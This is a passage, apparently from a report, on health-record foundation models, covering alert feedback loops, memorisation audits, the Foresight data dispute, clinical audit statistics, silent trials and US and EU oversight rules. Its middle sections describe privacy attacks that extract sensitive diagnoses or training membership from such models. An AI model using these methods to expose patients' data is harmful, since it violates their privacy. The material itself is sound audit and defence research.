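| Third, retrained again | 20% | Yes | 10% |

Each version accurately describes the records it learned from but looks wrong when engineers check it against later records. The shift detector would go off each time, and retraining in response would keep the cycle going.

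A model's alerts also change its inputs. If an alert for sepsis prompts a nurse to order a lactate test, the order enters the record, and a model that has learned to associate lactate tests with sepsis will then forecast a higher risk. Once such records become training data, the link between the test and the disease partly reflects the model's own earlier alerts.

Feedback complicates Kopanitsa's results too. The two systems whose calibration failed most, A and B, also led most directly to action, through a list of patients for the ward team and a live alert. Some of their apparent error could therefore come from patients whom the staff helped in time. Kopanitsa acknowledges that outcomes after deployment depend partly on the model, and recommends using missing inputs and delays as early warnings partly because this problem affects them less.

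Storing each alert with the patient's record would let engineers separate patients who got one from patients who didn't. But if every patient above the threshold gets an alert, there are no similar patients without one for comparison. The hospital would then have to withhold some alerts at random, at least near the threshold, where it is least clear that alerts help.

Checking one hospital's care would not be enough for a model like Curiosity, because the health systems that supply its training data would also use it. If Epic later trains a successor on newer records, those records will include care that the first model influenced at many hospitals, and the tokens alone won't show which care it influenced.

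## Testing whether a model has memorised patients

A language model that produces a stranger's telephone number has plainly memorised it, because the number can't be inferred from general knowledge. It is harder to tell whether a health-record model has memorised a patient when it produces the code for depression. The model may have retained the code from one patient's record in its training data, or it may have inferred depression from the other entries in the record it was given, which is what doctors want it to do.

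*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between inferring a diagnosis and reproducing a memorised one with the example of a 36-year-old patient. If the record shows weight loss and a cough, a good model should identify tuberculosis as a possibility. If the record shows only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model predicts tuberculosis because the training data included this patient's diagnosis, it has disclosed a fact about a real person.

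We can make the distinction exact by imagining two models that differ only in whether their training data included this patient's record. Both receive the same prompt, the part of the record that someone already knows.

> memorisation = P(tuberculosis, from the model trained with the record) − P(tuberculosis, from the model trained without it)

If a model trained on the patient's record gives 40% and one that never saw the record gives 39%, nearly all of the forecast is inference, but if the second model gives 0.1%, the first has memorised the patient. Researchers can't retrain a large model once for every patient, so they usually compare patients from the training data with similar patients whom the developers held out instead.

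### Six tests of one model

Tonekaboni's team devised six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, which can both generate records and turn them into representations. Its training data come from MIMIC-IV, which researchers can obtain, so the team knew whose records to look for. In the tests, a hypothetical attacker can enter prompts and see outputs but has no access to the weights. The team varied how much the attacker knows about a patient: nothing, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record.

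The trajectory test measures how closely a generated future resembles the patient's real one. The team used an older medical model, Med-BERT, to place each code in a space where related codes lie close together. Two antibiotics for the same infection then count as nearly the same prediction, whereas an exact comparison of codes would treat them as different. Software then matches the codes in one sequence to those in the other in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a match is larger if the codes are unrelated, and it rises with every hour between their times.

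For 3,000 training patients, the average distance over 100 generated codes fell as the prompt grew longer. This would happen even if the model had memorised nothing, because a longer history makes any patient easier to predict. The closest matches were harmless short stretches of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

The sensitivity test focuses on diagnoses that could harm patients if revealed. The team chose infections such as HIV and hepatitis, abuse of alcohol or drugs, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. They removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, sampled many futures, and flagged a patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. For each of these three groups of conditions, between 5% and 7% of patients had a diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC and then how many of the flags were correct.

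| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548, no flags | 0.622, no flags | 0.604, no flags |
| 10 codes | 0.672, 6 of 17 | 0.706, 49 of 105 | 0.669, 8 of 9 |
| 20 codes | 0.697, 8 of 18 | 0.719, 41 of 69 | 0.681, 11 of 15 |
| 50 codes | 0.742, 23 of 56 | 0.751, 162 of 281 | 0.724, 202 of 280 |

Someone who knows only a patient's age learns almost nothing more from the model. Given 50 codes, the model correctly flagged 202 patients with a mental illness, about 11% of those who had one. Those patients might not want this disclosed, however the model arrived at it. But the table doesn't show how much of this is memorisation, because the team did not report the same figures for held-out patients. A model that had learned only general medical patterns would also do better with 50 codes than with 10.

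### A history of falls

Tonekaboni and colleagues looked at individual flags to separate the two explanations. One prompt contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of futures, which they accepted as reasonable inference. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of futures. They saw no relevant cue in the prompt and counted this as a failure that needed further investigation.

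The case is weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears. Repeated falls are unusual at 48, and a doctor might ask such a patient about drinking. The result is also only one point above the threshold. If the team sampled 200 futures, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a repeat test could easily have raised no flag. It would be useful to test held-out patients who also had falls and a short emergency visit. If the model gave them about 31% too, it would be applying a general pattern, perhaps an unfair one, rather than revealing anything it had retained about this person.

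For flagged cases, the team proposes a perturbation test, which changes an identifying detail such as age and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the prediction disappears after this small change, it may have depended on recognising one person. The team checked the idea on artificial digit sequences, using a toy model built to produce a 9 whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.4%.

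Results on real records are harder to interpret. In one example of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, EHRMamba2 made similar predictions for patients of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. Its forecast of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, but that doesn't prove memorisation, because a doctor's forecast might also fall. A stable forecast doesn't rule out memorisation either, because the model could identify a patient from an unusual pair of codes and ignore age.

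The sub-population test is meant to find groups at higher risk. The team prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Two prompts led to worrying predictions of sensitive conditions, but the rare codes in those prompts were for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, which already point to conditions of that kind. The test flagged nothing among patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the data and are easier to identify.

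### Representations and membership

The remaining two tests suit models that hospitals use as encoders. In the probing test, the team trained classifiers to recover the sensitive diagnoses from EHRMamba2's representations of the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.57, even when the classifiers could learn from part of the training data.

Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a pass, but it is hard to reconcile with their other results. When the same model generated futures from 50 codes, its forecasts of the same diagnoses had AUROCs above 0.72. The model must therefore have contained some useful information. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers failed to extract it, and a better attacker might succeed.

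Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker needs much of the record already, runs it through the model, and looks at the events the model found hardest to predict:

> membership score = average of log(probability the model gave to each event), over the least probable events

Suppose a record contains an unusual diagnosis to which the model would normally give a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the model instead gives it 1 in 50, the record may have been in its training data. The team compared scores for 10,000 samples from the training and test groups, using up to 1,024 tokens of each record. Scores were slightly higher for training patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

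How much a successful attack would reveal depends on whose records the developers used to train the model. Learning that a person's records were in the training data would reveal their diagnosis if the data came from an HIV clinic, but almost nothing if it covered nearly everyone in a country.

### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

Researchers at Imperial College London added the missing comparison in a November 2026 audit, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on the MIMIC-IV records of 228,508 patients, using ETHOS tokens, and kept other patients' records out of the training data. They tested the model at three stages of training.

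A test of whether the model could reconstruct records used 3,000 patients from each group. The model received varying amounts of context, always ending at token 400, and then predicted the next 100 tokens by choosing the most probable one each time. More context improved its predictions for both groups. It did better on training patients only in the two later stages, with 320 to 400 tokens of context, and the gap was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra correct token per 100.

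Next they tested whether the model had memorised diagnoses of depression, which appear in about 12% of patients' records. They chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis, and gave the model the shortest opening of each record that distinguished the patient from everyone else in the training data. These openings identify a patient but contain little medical information, so a correct prediction is harder to explain as inference. The model generated 20 futures for each patient, and the researchers repeated the test with patients who didn't have the diagnosis. These are the results from the stage of training when the model predicted held-out records best.

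| Futures that contained depression | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Patients without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model produced the depression diagnosis about five percentage points more often for patients who had it, so even these short openings seem to contain some clue. But among patients with depression, it produced the diagnosis no more often for training patients than for held-out ones, so there is no sign of memorisation. At the other two stages, the difference between training and held-out patients was also small enough to be due to chance.

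### Random canaries

Even a careful comparison of clinical codes leaves some doubt about whether a model has memorised a patient, because researchers can't know exactly how predictable each patient's diagnosis was. They can remove this doubt by adding a fact to the training data that nobody could predict from medical knowledge. Security researchers call such a planted fact a canary.

The Imperial team gave each patient one of two meaningless tokens, A or B, at random and in equal numbers. They placed it at the very end of the record and trained a second model on the altered records. Then they gave this model each patient's record without the label and measured which of the two it favoured:

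> *π* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of the patient's own label − score of the other label))
>
> *μ* = 2*π* − 1

*π* is the probability of the correct label when only A and B are possible, and *μ* is 0 when A and B are equally likely. If the correct label scores 0.2 higher than the other, *π* is 0.55 and *μ* is 0.10.

A diabetic is no more likely than anyone else to be labelled A, so a model that has learned only medicine must perform at chance. The model should also perform at chance on held-out patients, because it was never trained on their labels. Any better performance on training patients must come from retained links between individual records and their labels. The AUROCs below give the probability that the model scores A higher relative to B for a random patient labelled A than for a random patient labelled B.

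| Model | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full data, best stage | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Full data, end of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Only 1,000 patients, deliberately overfitted | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The 0.549 is small but real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.547 to 0.551. The model had memorised something about its patients as a group, but this would be of very little use to someone who wanted to know about one of them. At the best stage, *μ* was above 0.1 for 30,529 patients and below −0.1 for 22,311, so an attacker who guessed only about these patients would be right 58% of the time. Only one patient out of 228,508 had a correct label with a probability above 75%, and one had a wrong label with equal confidence.

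The last row is the control, for which the researchers trained a model on so few patients that it was bound to memorise them. The test detected this memorisation perfectly, which makes it harder to attribute the weak result to an insensitive test.

Getting such a clear result requires training a second model. The team budgeted four days for training, which is affordable at this size, but training a model like Curiosity twice would be very expensive. The result also applies directly only to the model with the canaries, and indirectly to the one that people will use. The two performed very similarly here, with average AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.817 on five hospital tasks. Developers could instead train a single model with canaries and block the two tokens from its output, but a hospital that buys a finished model does not have this option.

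### What a stronger leak could look like

The average gap can be small even if a few patients are badly exposed. The reconstruction gap of about 0.65 points would be the same if 30 of the 3,000 training patients each had 65 extra tokens reconstructed correctly and the rest had none. The canary results make such a group less likely, since almost no label was recoverable with confidence. But each label was a random letter at the end of a record, and a model may retain that differently from a rare diagnosis in the middle.

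The depression test has a narrower gap, because about a third of the patients with depression first received the code after their 1,000th token, which is roughly as far as the generated futures reached. Prompting with short openings is also a weak attack. A former spouse or an employer might know about an operation, a pregnancy and two hospital stays, and could use them to write a much more revealing prompt. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model to reproduce records.

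Both studies used small models and the records of one Boston hospital. Larger models do not necessarily memorise more, because they usually have more patients to learn from. The Imperial model has about 217 parameters for each training patient, while the latest Curiosity has about 23 for each patient in its data set. By this crude measure, Curiosity has less capacity to store individuals, but it may not use that capacity evenly. The Imperial team recommends measuring how canary recovery changes with model size, amount of data and length of training.

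Epic (2026) made a much stronger claim on 6 March, when it stated that nothing in Curiosity identifies a patient and that researchers who use the model cannot get patients' data out of it. Epic cited no memorisation test. The first part of the claim rests on the removal of names and similar details from Cosmos, but an unusual series of events can still identify one person. The second part is a prediction about what attackers can do. Epic is well placed to check it because Waxler and colleagues split patients at random into training and test groups, so the company already has the comparison group that the reconstruction and depression tests need. Neither test requires a new model.

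### Foresight and the permission to use records

Patients and doctors may object to training a model on medical records even if the model leaks nothing. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a generator called Foresight inside NHS England's secure computing environment. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered more than 10 billion events from about 57 million people, without their names. Some of the data came from general practitioners, who had supplied it for research on Covid-19.

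*Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025) reports that on 29 May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the doctors had not known about this use of the data and were unsure whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The researchers lost access to the data, so their abstract for a conference that October, published by HDR UK (2025), gives no quantitative results.

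The fullest account of what followed is *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a campaign group that strongly opposes the project. It reports that the Commissioner treated NHS England, not the research institute HDR UK, as the body responsible for the data, which removed the basis of the complaint. The researchers released a paper in August 2026, but none of their results had been through the checks required before anything leaves the secure environment. medConfidential describes the project as still paused. New government directions allow the same GP data to go to approved studies whose participants have consented, as NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* explains. Foresight used the records of a whole population, not of volunteers, so the directions do not appear to cover it.

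A memorisation audit is relevant to what may happen to the model now, though it couldn't have settled whether the researchers had permission. NHS England keeps the trained model inside the secure environment along with the data. medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that only findings should leave and that the model should stay, because a large model may contain patient data in a form nobody can check. The Imperial audit suggests that people can check at least part of this, provided someone plants the canaries before training or keeps a group of patients out of the training data.

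## Clinical audit and the duty of human review

Hospitals check much of their own work through clinical audit, which does not require anyone to justify a decision. Audit is a repeated cycle in which staff set a standard of care, measure their practice against it, make a change and measure again. Suppose a hospital decides that 90% of patients with a broken hip should have surgery within 36 hours. Auditors read 100 records and find that 72 patients did. Most of the late operations were at weekends, so the hospital adds a Saturday operating list, and the next audit finds 88.

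The auditors needed a standard, a record of what happened and when, and something the hospital could change, but they didn't need to know what a surgeon was thinking. Talking to the surgeons might have led them to the weekend problem sooner, but the figure of 72 would be the same even if every surgeon had explained the delays badly. Auditors can put a model that produces only codes and risk figures through the same cycle. They can check whether its alerts meet a standard, and the hospital can raise the threshold, exclude some patients or switch the model off without knowing how it works inside.

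Clinical audits evaluate alerts in bulk, but a doctor has to act on them one at a time. Whether a person can review a single recommendation also matters under American and European law, and such review is harder to arrange when the model works in codes rather than human language.

### From hip X-rays to a sepsis alert

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out an audit procedure for AI systems, building on a general framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others. Its worked example is a model that finds broken hips on X-rays. A hypothetical hospital that uses an EHR foundation model to warn of sepsis can show how each stage changes when the inputs are codes. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of developing sepsis within 12 hours and alerts a nurse if it passes a threshold. In a typical month, it flags 200 of 5,200 patients.

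The auditors start by scoping the audit. They write down what the model is for, who will use it, on which patients, what improvement the hospital expects, and any outcome that should never happen. For the hip model, the expected improvements included faster admission and surgery. For a generator, "predicts patients' futures" is too vague to audit, so the scope has to name one question, one group of patients, one moment of prediction and one response. If the hospital also wanted to forecast readmission, it would need a second audit.

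Next, the auditors map how the model and the ward work, and list what could go wrong. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. A failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, not a single error. The auditors score each failure mode on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and, if useful, how hard it is to detect. They then combine the scores into a risk priority number. In this example, the scores run from 1 to 4, and the auditors multiply them.

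| Possible failure of the sepsis alert | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory renames its lactate test, and the software drops the results | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Alerts come after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Staff record infections less often, so patients look healthier than they are | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The hip audit did not score detection, because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures and the scores would all have been similar. Detection is worth scoring for models that read codes. A renamed test and a change in recording habits may be equally severe and rare, but software can catch the renamed test within an hour by counting dropped events, while the change in habits is harder to detect because every code remains valid. The resulting number helps auditors decide what to look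 at first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk.

The auditors then collect descriptions of the model and its data sets, earlier evaluations, and a diagram of how data travel from their source to the model. They seldom need the training data, because a network can make almost no errors on those data and still fail in use. They also don't need the weights if they can submit cases and see the output. For a coded model, the diagram is probably the most useful of these documents, since it shows where a lactate result becomes a token or gets lost. The hospital should also save the exact string of tokens behind every alert, because staff add and correct entries later, and an auditor who opens the record in March won't find what the model received in January.

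### Looking for errors, groups and shortcuts

Auditors begin testing with exploratory error analysis, in which they look for what the model's false alarms and misses have in common. The hip model was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but the auditors noticed that many of its errors involved abnormal bones or joints. They labelled every such case in the data and found that the model was wrong in 50% of them.

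Auditors of a coded model can't spot a pattern by reading hundreds of strings of tokens the way a radiologist can spot a deformed bone, so they would have software compare how often each token appears in the errors and in the correct cases. With a vocabulary of 7,105 tokens, like that of the first Curiosity, as many as 355 could differ at the 5% significance level by chance, so any token flagged this way needs checking on new cases. The auditors should also read the doctors' notes for the same patients, which the model never received, because they may explain the error. The notes might show, for example, that the patient spoke no English and the nurses recorded symptoms late.

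Auditors also compare a model's performance across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or something specific to the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a collapsed lung on X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 0.77 for those without one. The subgroup test revealed that the model had partly learned to detect the drain, without requiring any account of the model's reasoning. The same kind of test, comparing sepsis alerts from before and after the first suspicious order, exposed the weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model.

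Codes make subgroups easy to define, because the record already labels who has diabetes, while the hip auditors had to label bones by hand. But the patients without a diabetes code include some with undiagnosed diabetes, and subgroup tests based on codes cannot identify them. Small groups also produce false leads, so Liu and colleagues treat the results as suspicions to confirm in a large enough sample.

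In adversarial testing, auditors change the input to see whether they can make the model fail. This is easier with records than with images, because editing a record takes seconds. The auditors might swap two results from the same blood sample, which should make no difference. They might also delete the order for a lactate test but keep the result, to see how much the alert depends on a doctor having suspected a problem.

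Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because such a model is likely to fail later. This part of the method depends on the model's reasons. With a coded model, auditors can catch these errors only when an edit or a subgroup exposes them.

Last, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can require a second opinion, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. If errors cluster among patients with a certain code, software can exclude those patients automatically, though Liu and colleagues caution that this may leave some groups with worse care. They also suggest a hard stop. The hospital agrees on a minimum level of performance in advance and takes the system out of use at once if it falls below that level.

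### How many charts to read

Suppose the hospital's standard is that 30% of sepsis alerts should be true, meaning that a reviewer who reads the patient's chart agrees that sepsis was developing. Doctors review all 200 alerts each month. The share will vary by chance even if nothing changes, so the hospital plots it on a control chart, whose limits lie three standard errors either side of the standard:

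> limits = 30% ± 3 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) = 30% ± 9.7 points

The limits are therefore about 20% and 40%. A month with 40 or fewer true alerts, or with 80 or more, calls for an investigation. If the true share stays at 30%, the monthly count will cross a limit by chance about once in thirty years. A month above the upper limit might mean that the reviewers have become more lenient.

The chart is slow to detect small declines. If the true share dropped to 20%, each month's figure would have a slightly better than even chance of crossing the lower limit. If the true share dropped to 25%, the chance would be about 6% a month, and the hospital would wait 17 months on average for a figure to cross the limit.

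A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. Each month, the hospital calculates how far the number of true alerts fell short of the expected 60, subtracts 5 to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. If the underlying share of true alerts is 25%, the typical shortfall is 10, so the total rises by about 5 a month and passes an alarm level of 21 in about the fifth month. False alarms remain very rare at that level.

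A simpler approach is to set the triggers as fixed percentages. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose that staff review a model if its AUROC falls by more than 5% or its calibration slope is off by more than 20%, and return to the previous version in the most serious cases. The ward deterioration model that Kopanitsa followed lost 4.9% of its AUROC, which would not have triggered a review. Its calibration slope would have triggered one, but only after the first six months. Fixed percentages also don't account for sample size, so a 5% fall in a small hospital could easily be due to chance. Al-Horani and Tadesse do advise hospitals to adjust the figures to their own patients.

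True alerts are only half of the audit, because a model could meet the 30% standard and still miss most patients with sepsis. To find the misses, reviewers have to read the charts of patients the model did not flag. Suppose they read 300, chosen at random, and find no sepsis. The true rate of misses could still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is the rate *p* at which 300 clean charts in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

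> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of charts gives a quick estimate of the limit. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

With a limit of 1%, the model could be missing up to 50 cases a month among the hospital's 5,000 unflagged patients. It catches about 60, so the 300 clean charts are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 55% (60 of 110 cases) to 100%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean charts. The reviewers could find misses faster by reading the charts of unflagged patients who later went to intensive care or received antibiotics, but that sample can't give a limit for all 5,000.

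### Silent trials

A hospital can test a model in a silent trial, running it on live patients but hiding the output from staff, before it lets any alert reach a nurse. *The silent trial* describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict obstruction in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial, the same as guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients.

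That model read images, but a silent trial would be at least as useful for models that read codes. Because the trial runs on the live feed, it would show within the first hour whether unfamiliar local names were making the software drop events.

Hiding alerts from nurses also keeps the model from changing the outcomes auditors use to judge it, because nobody treats a patient in response to an alert they haven't seen. But this also means the trial can't show whether nurses will respond usefully, and it leaves the hospital with the difficult question of what to do if a hidden alert appears to be right about a patient whom staff have overlooked.

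When an outcome takes a long time to appear, *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an earlier sign that correlates with it. A hospital testing a two-year forecast of heart failure might check it after three months against blood tests for strain on the heart. This saves time, but a forecast that predicts the blood test results well could still predict heart failure poorly.

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Hospitals trying to fill this gap have little guidance. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a worldwide review found huge variation in how researchers conduct silent trials and measure success. A developer's statement that a model has passed a silent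 trial therefore means little without details of the trial's methods and its criteria for success.

### Testing the records themselves

An audit of alerts does not check the underlying records, but a fault in them can stop a good model from working. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2026), in *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records*, adapted the programmers' practice of writing small automatic tests for each part of their code. In their method, Medical Data Pecking, a language model searches the medical literature and writes tests of what the data should show, such as how many people with type 2 diabetes should also have another given condition. A second language model checks the expected figures and corrects or discards bad tests, and software then runs the remaining tests.

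The team tried this on patients with diabetes, kidney disease, high blood pressure and heart failure, from three data sets. The method produced between 55 and 73 tests for each group. The most useful result came from the heart failure patients, whose data came from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. Some diagnoses seemed to be almost absent because their codes had been recorded without decimal points, so standard software did not recognise them. Conventional checks had passed these entries because they were not blank. A hospital could make the same mistake by sending E11621 to a model whose software expects E11.621.

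The method is close to useless as a general alarm in its present form, though, because 90% to 97% of the tests failed. One reviewer checked the expected figures against published sources and found that 35% to 93% were valid, depending on the group. But the failure rate was just as high among the tests with verified figures. Girshovitz and colleagues explain that a failure often reflects how researchers selected the patients. People in intensive care differ from the general population, so a test based on national averages will fail even when every entry is correct.

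A hospital could make the tests more useful by looking first at those that find no cases at all, since a common disease rarely disappears for medical reasons. It could also replace the national averages with its own figures from last year, or with those from the model's training data, so that a failed test would indicate a change. Passing the tests would still prove little. Girshovitz and colleagues, who also suggest local baselines, warn that researchers may take the absence of a warning as proof that the data are sound.

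This is also a good way to use a language model to oversee a coded one. The language model supplies expectations about the data, which people can check against published sources, and it does not have to guess why the forecaster produced a figure.

### Monitoring across hospitals

Few hospitals have the staff to monitor every AI product they buy. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a shared monitoring service at two NHS hospital trusts in England. Each trust processes its patients' data on its own network and shares only summary results. The researchers simulated live use of two commercial AI products with old chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

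FAMOS monitors signs of trouble instead of accuracy, so it needs no correct answers. One part flags unusual inputs. At the first site it flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, and 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. Another part uses CUSUM charts to check whether each product has started reporting a finding more or less often than expected for patients of that age and sex. Most findings were stable, and the charts signalled a change in four. Some of the four may be due to chance, because each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the team ran one for every combination of finding, product and direction of change.

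The third part measures how often human readers accept the AI's findings. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at the first site, but at the second the fitted trend rose from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the last session. This could be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, or the readers may have learned when the AI products were right. Luis and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no correct answers to compare the readings with, and no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. However, the readers' circumstances differed in a suggestive way. Those at the first site were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted the work around clinical and on-call duties.

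The output charts would work equally well for a sepsis model, because they need only a list of alerts. A count of unknown or missing codes could replace image analysis for monitoring the inputs. Agreement between clinicians and the model is harder to assess, because a radiologist can form an opinion by looking at the X-ray, but a nurse who accepts a sepsis forecast can't yet observe the 12 hours it covers.

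The study also lost the input and output data from the second site because the platform deleted them after 30 days, before the team collected them. Auditors of a sepsis alert would have the same problem if the hospital did not keep the token strings until someone had reviewed the charts.

### Cost, delay and biased reviewers

If each chart takes 15 minutes, reviewing 200 alerts and 300 unflagged patients takes 125 hours, most of a month's work for one person. That covers only one of the hundreds of questions a generator can answer. The sensible response is to block every forecast that the hospital lacks the resources to audit, although this gives up part of the models' appeal. Hospitals that use the same model could share the work. Twenty of them reading 150 charts each would reach the 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1%, but the limit would apply to their average, and one hospital could be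 much worse.

Audit is also slow. The alert could do harm for months before the chart crosses a limit, so the hospital still needs checks for dataset shift, which can give earlier warning.

Reviewers may be biased too. A doctor who knows that the model flagged a patient may look harder for sepsis and diagnose it in a doubtful case. The hospital can reduce this bias by mixing flagged and unflagged charts and hiding which is which. It can't eliminate the bias, because a chart may still reveal that there was an alert. A nurse may have recorded it, or there may be a sudden cluster of tests at three in the morning.

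A more serious problem is that successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Suppose 60 of the month's 200 alerts are correct, and antibiotics work so quickly in 20 of those patients that their organs never begin to fail. A reviewer who requires organ failure will count only 40 true alerts, the number at which the control chart signals a fault. The hospital might then switch off an alert that was saving lives. Reviewers could recover some of these cases by judging the patient's condition at the time of the alert, using cultures taken before treatment. Comparing the results with those of the silent trial would also help, as would withholding some alerts at random.

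The case for auditing AI this way rests more on the logic of audit than on proof that it works for AI. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on AI in clinical use, found many proposals for ownership, reporting and retirement of models but limited direct evidence of how organisations do these things. Even so, a coded model has everything an audit requires, and the difficulties of auditing it also arise when hospitals audit doctors.

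### The American test: reviewing the basis

In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions can escape regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it has to meet four criteria that Congress added to the law in 2016:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional.
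4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document last updated on 29 January. Software that fails a criterion is not illegal, but the FDA can require its maker to meet the rules for medical devices, which may include approval before sale.

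The imagined sepsis alert fails however well it is explained, because the FDA holds that a doctor with an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that people rely on machines more under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sends an alert. They also include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, even if these come from the health record, because repeated measurements form a pattern. A coded model that reads frequent vital signs could therefore fail the first criterion as well.

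Software that forecasts further ahead is more likely to avoid the FDA's device rules, but the boundary is unclear. The FDA does not intend to enforce those rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few familiar measurements, provided it meets the other criteria. It does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate also counts as a device, partly because of urgency. A forecast of readmission within 30 days falls between these cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

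If the readmission forecast is not time-critical, the developer can meet most of the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion by plainly describing the software's purpose, inputs, training data and test results, and by noting anything missing from the patient's record. Listing the events the software dropped would be easy and useful to a doctor.

The FDA's example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram shows the difficulty. The use is not urgent, and the developer has described the purpose and the patients, but the software still fails, partly because the doctor isn't told which key variables influenced the recommendation. A coded model does not list these variables by itself. Attribution methods can produce a list, but a test on intensive-care models showed that such a list may be only a little better than a random one. The FDA asks for information that doctors can understand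 but does not set a test of whether the listed variables drove the forecast, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a list that misleads the doctor.

It would be more honest to give the doctor the model's record as the basis for its forecast. The screen could show that of 2,000 similar patients with forecasts between 10% and 20%, 290 came back within 30 days. One of the FDA's acceptable examples does something comparable by showing a patient with lung disease next to similar people in a database. From the record, the doctor could judge how far to trust the forecast, but could not see why the model gave it to this patient. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept this basis for a large neural network.

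Under the exemption, a developer who persuades the FDA that doctors can check the software avoids the agency's own review. If doctors can't really check a model's forecasts, patients are probably better off if the developer fails to persuade the FDA and has to submit evidence to it.

### The European test: people who can understand and intervene

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that people can oversee effectively. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that these people be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The stated aim, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes, is to reduce risks to health, safety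 and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

A coded model can plausibly meet these conditions. Validation results and subgroup tests describe its capacities and limitations, and control charts are a way to monitor it. Training can teach people what they need to know to interpret the output, such as that a forecast from 20 simulated futures is only approximate. Ignoring an alert or switching off the software requires no insight into the model. The listed abilities do not include tracing the reasons for a single forecast.

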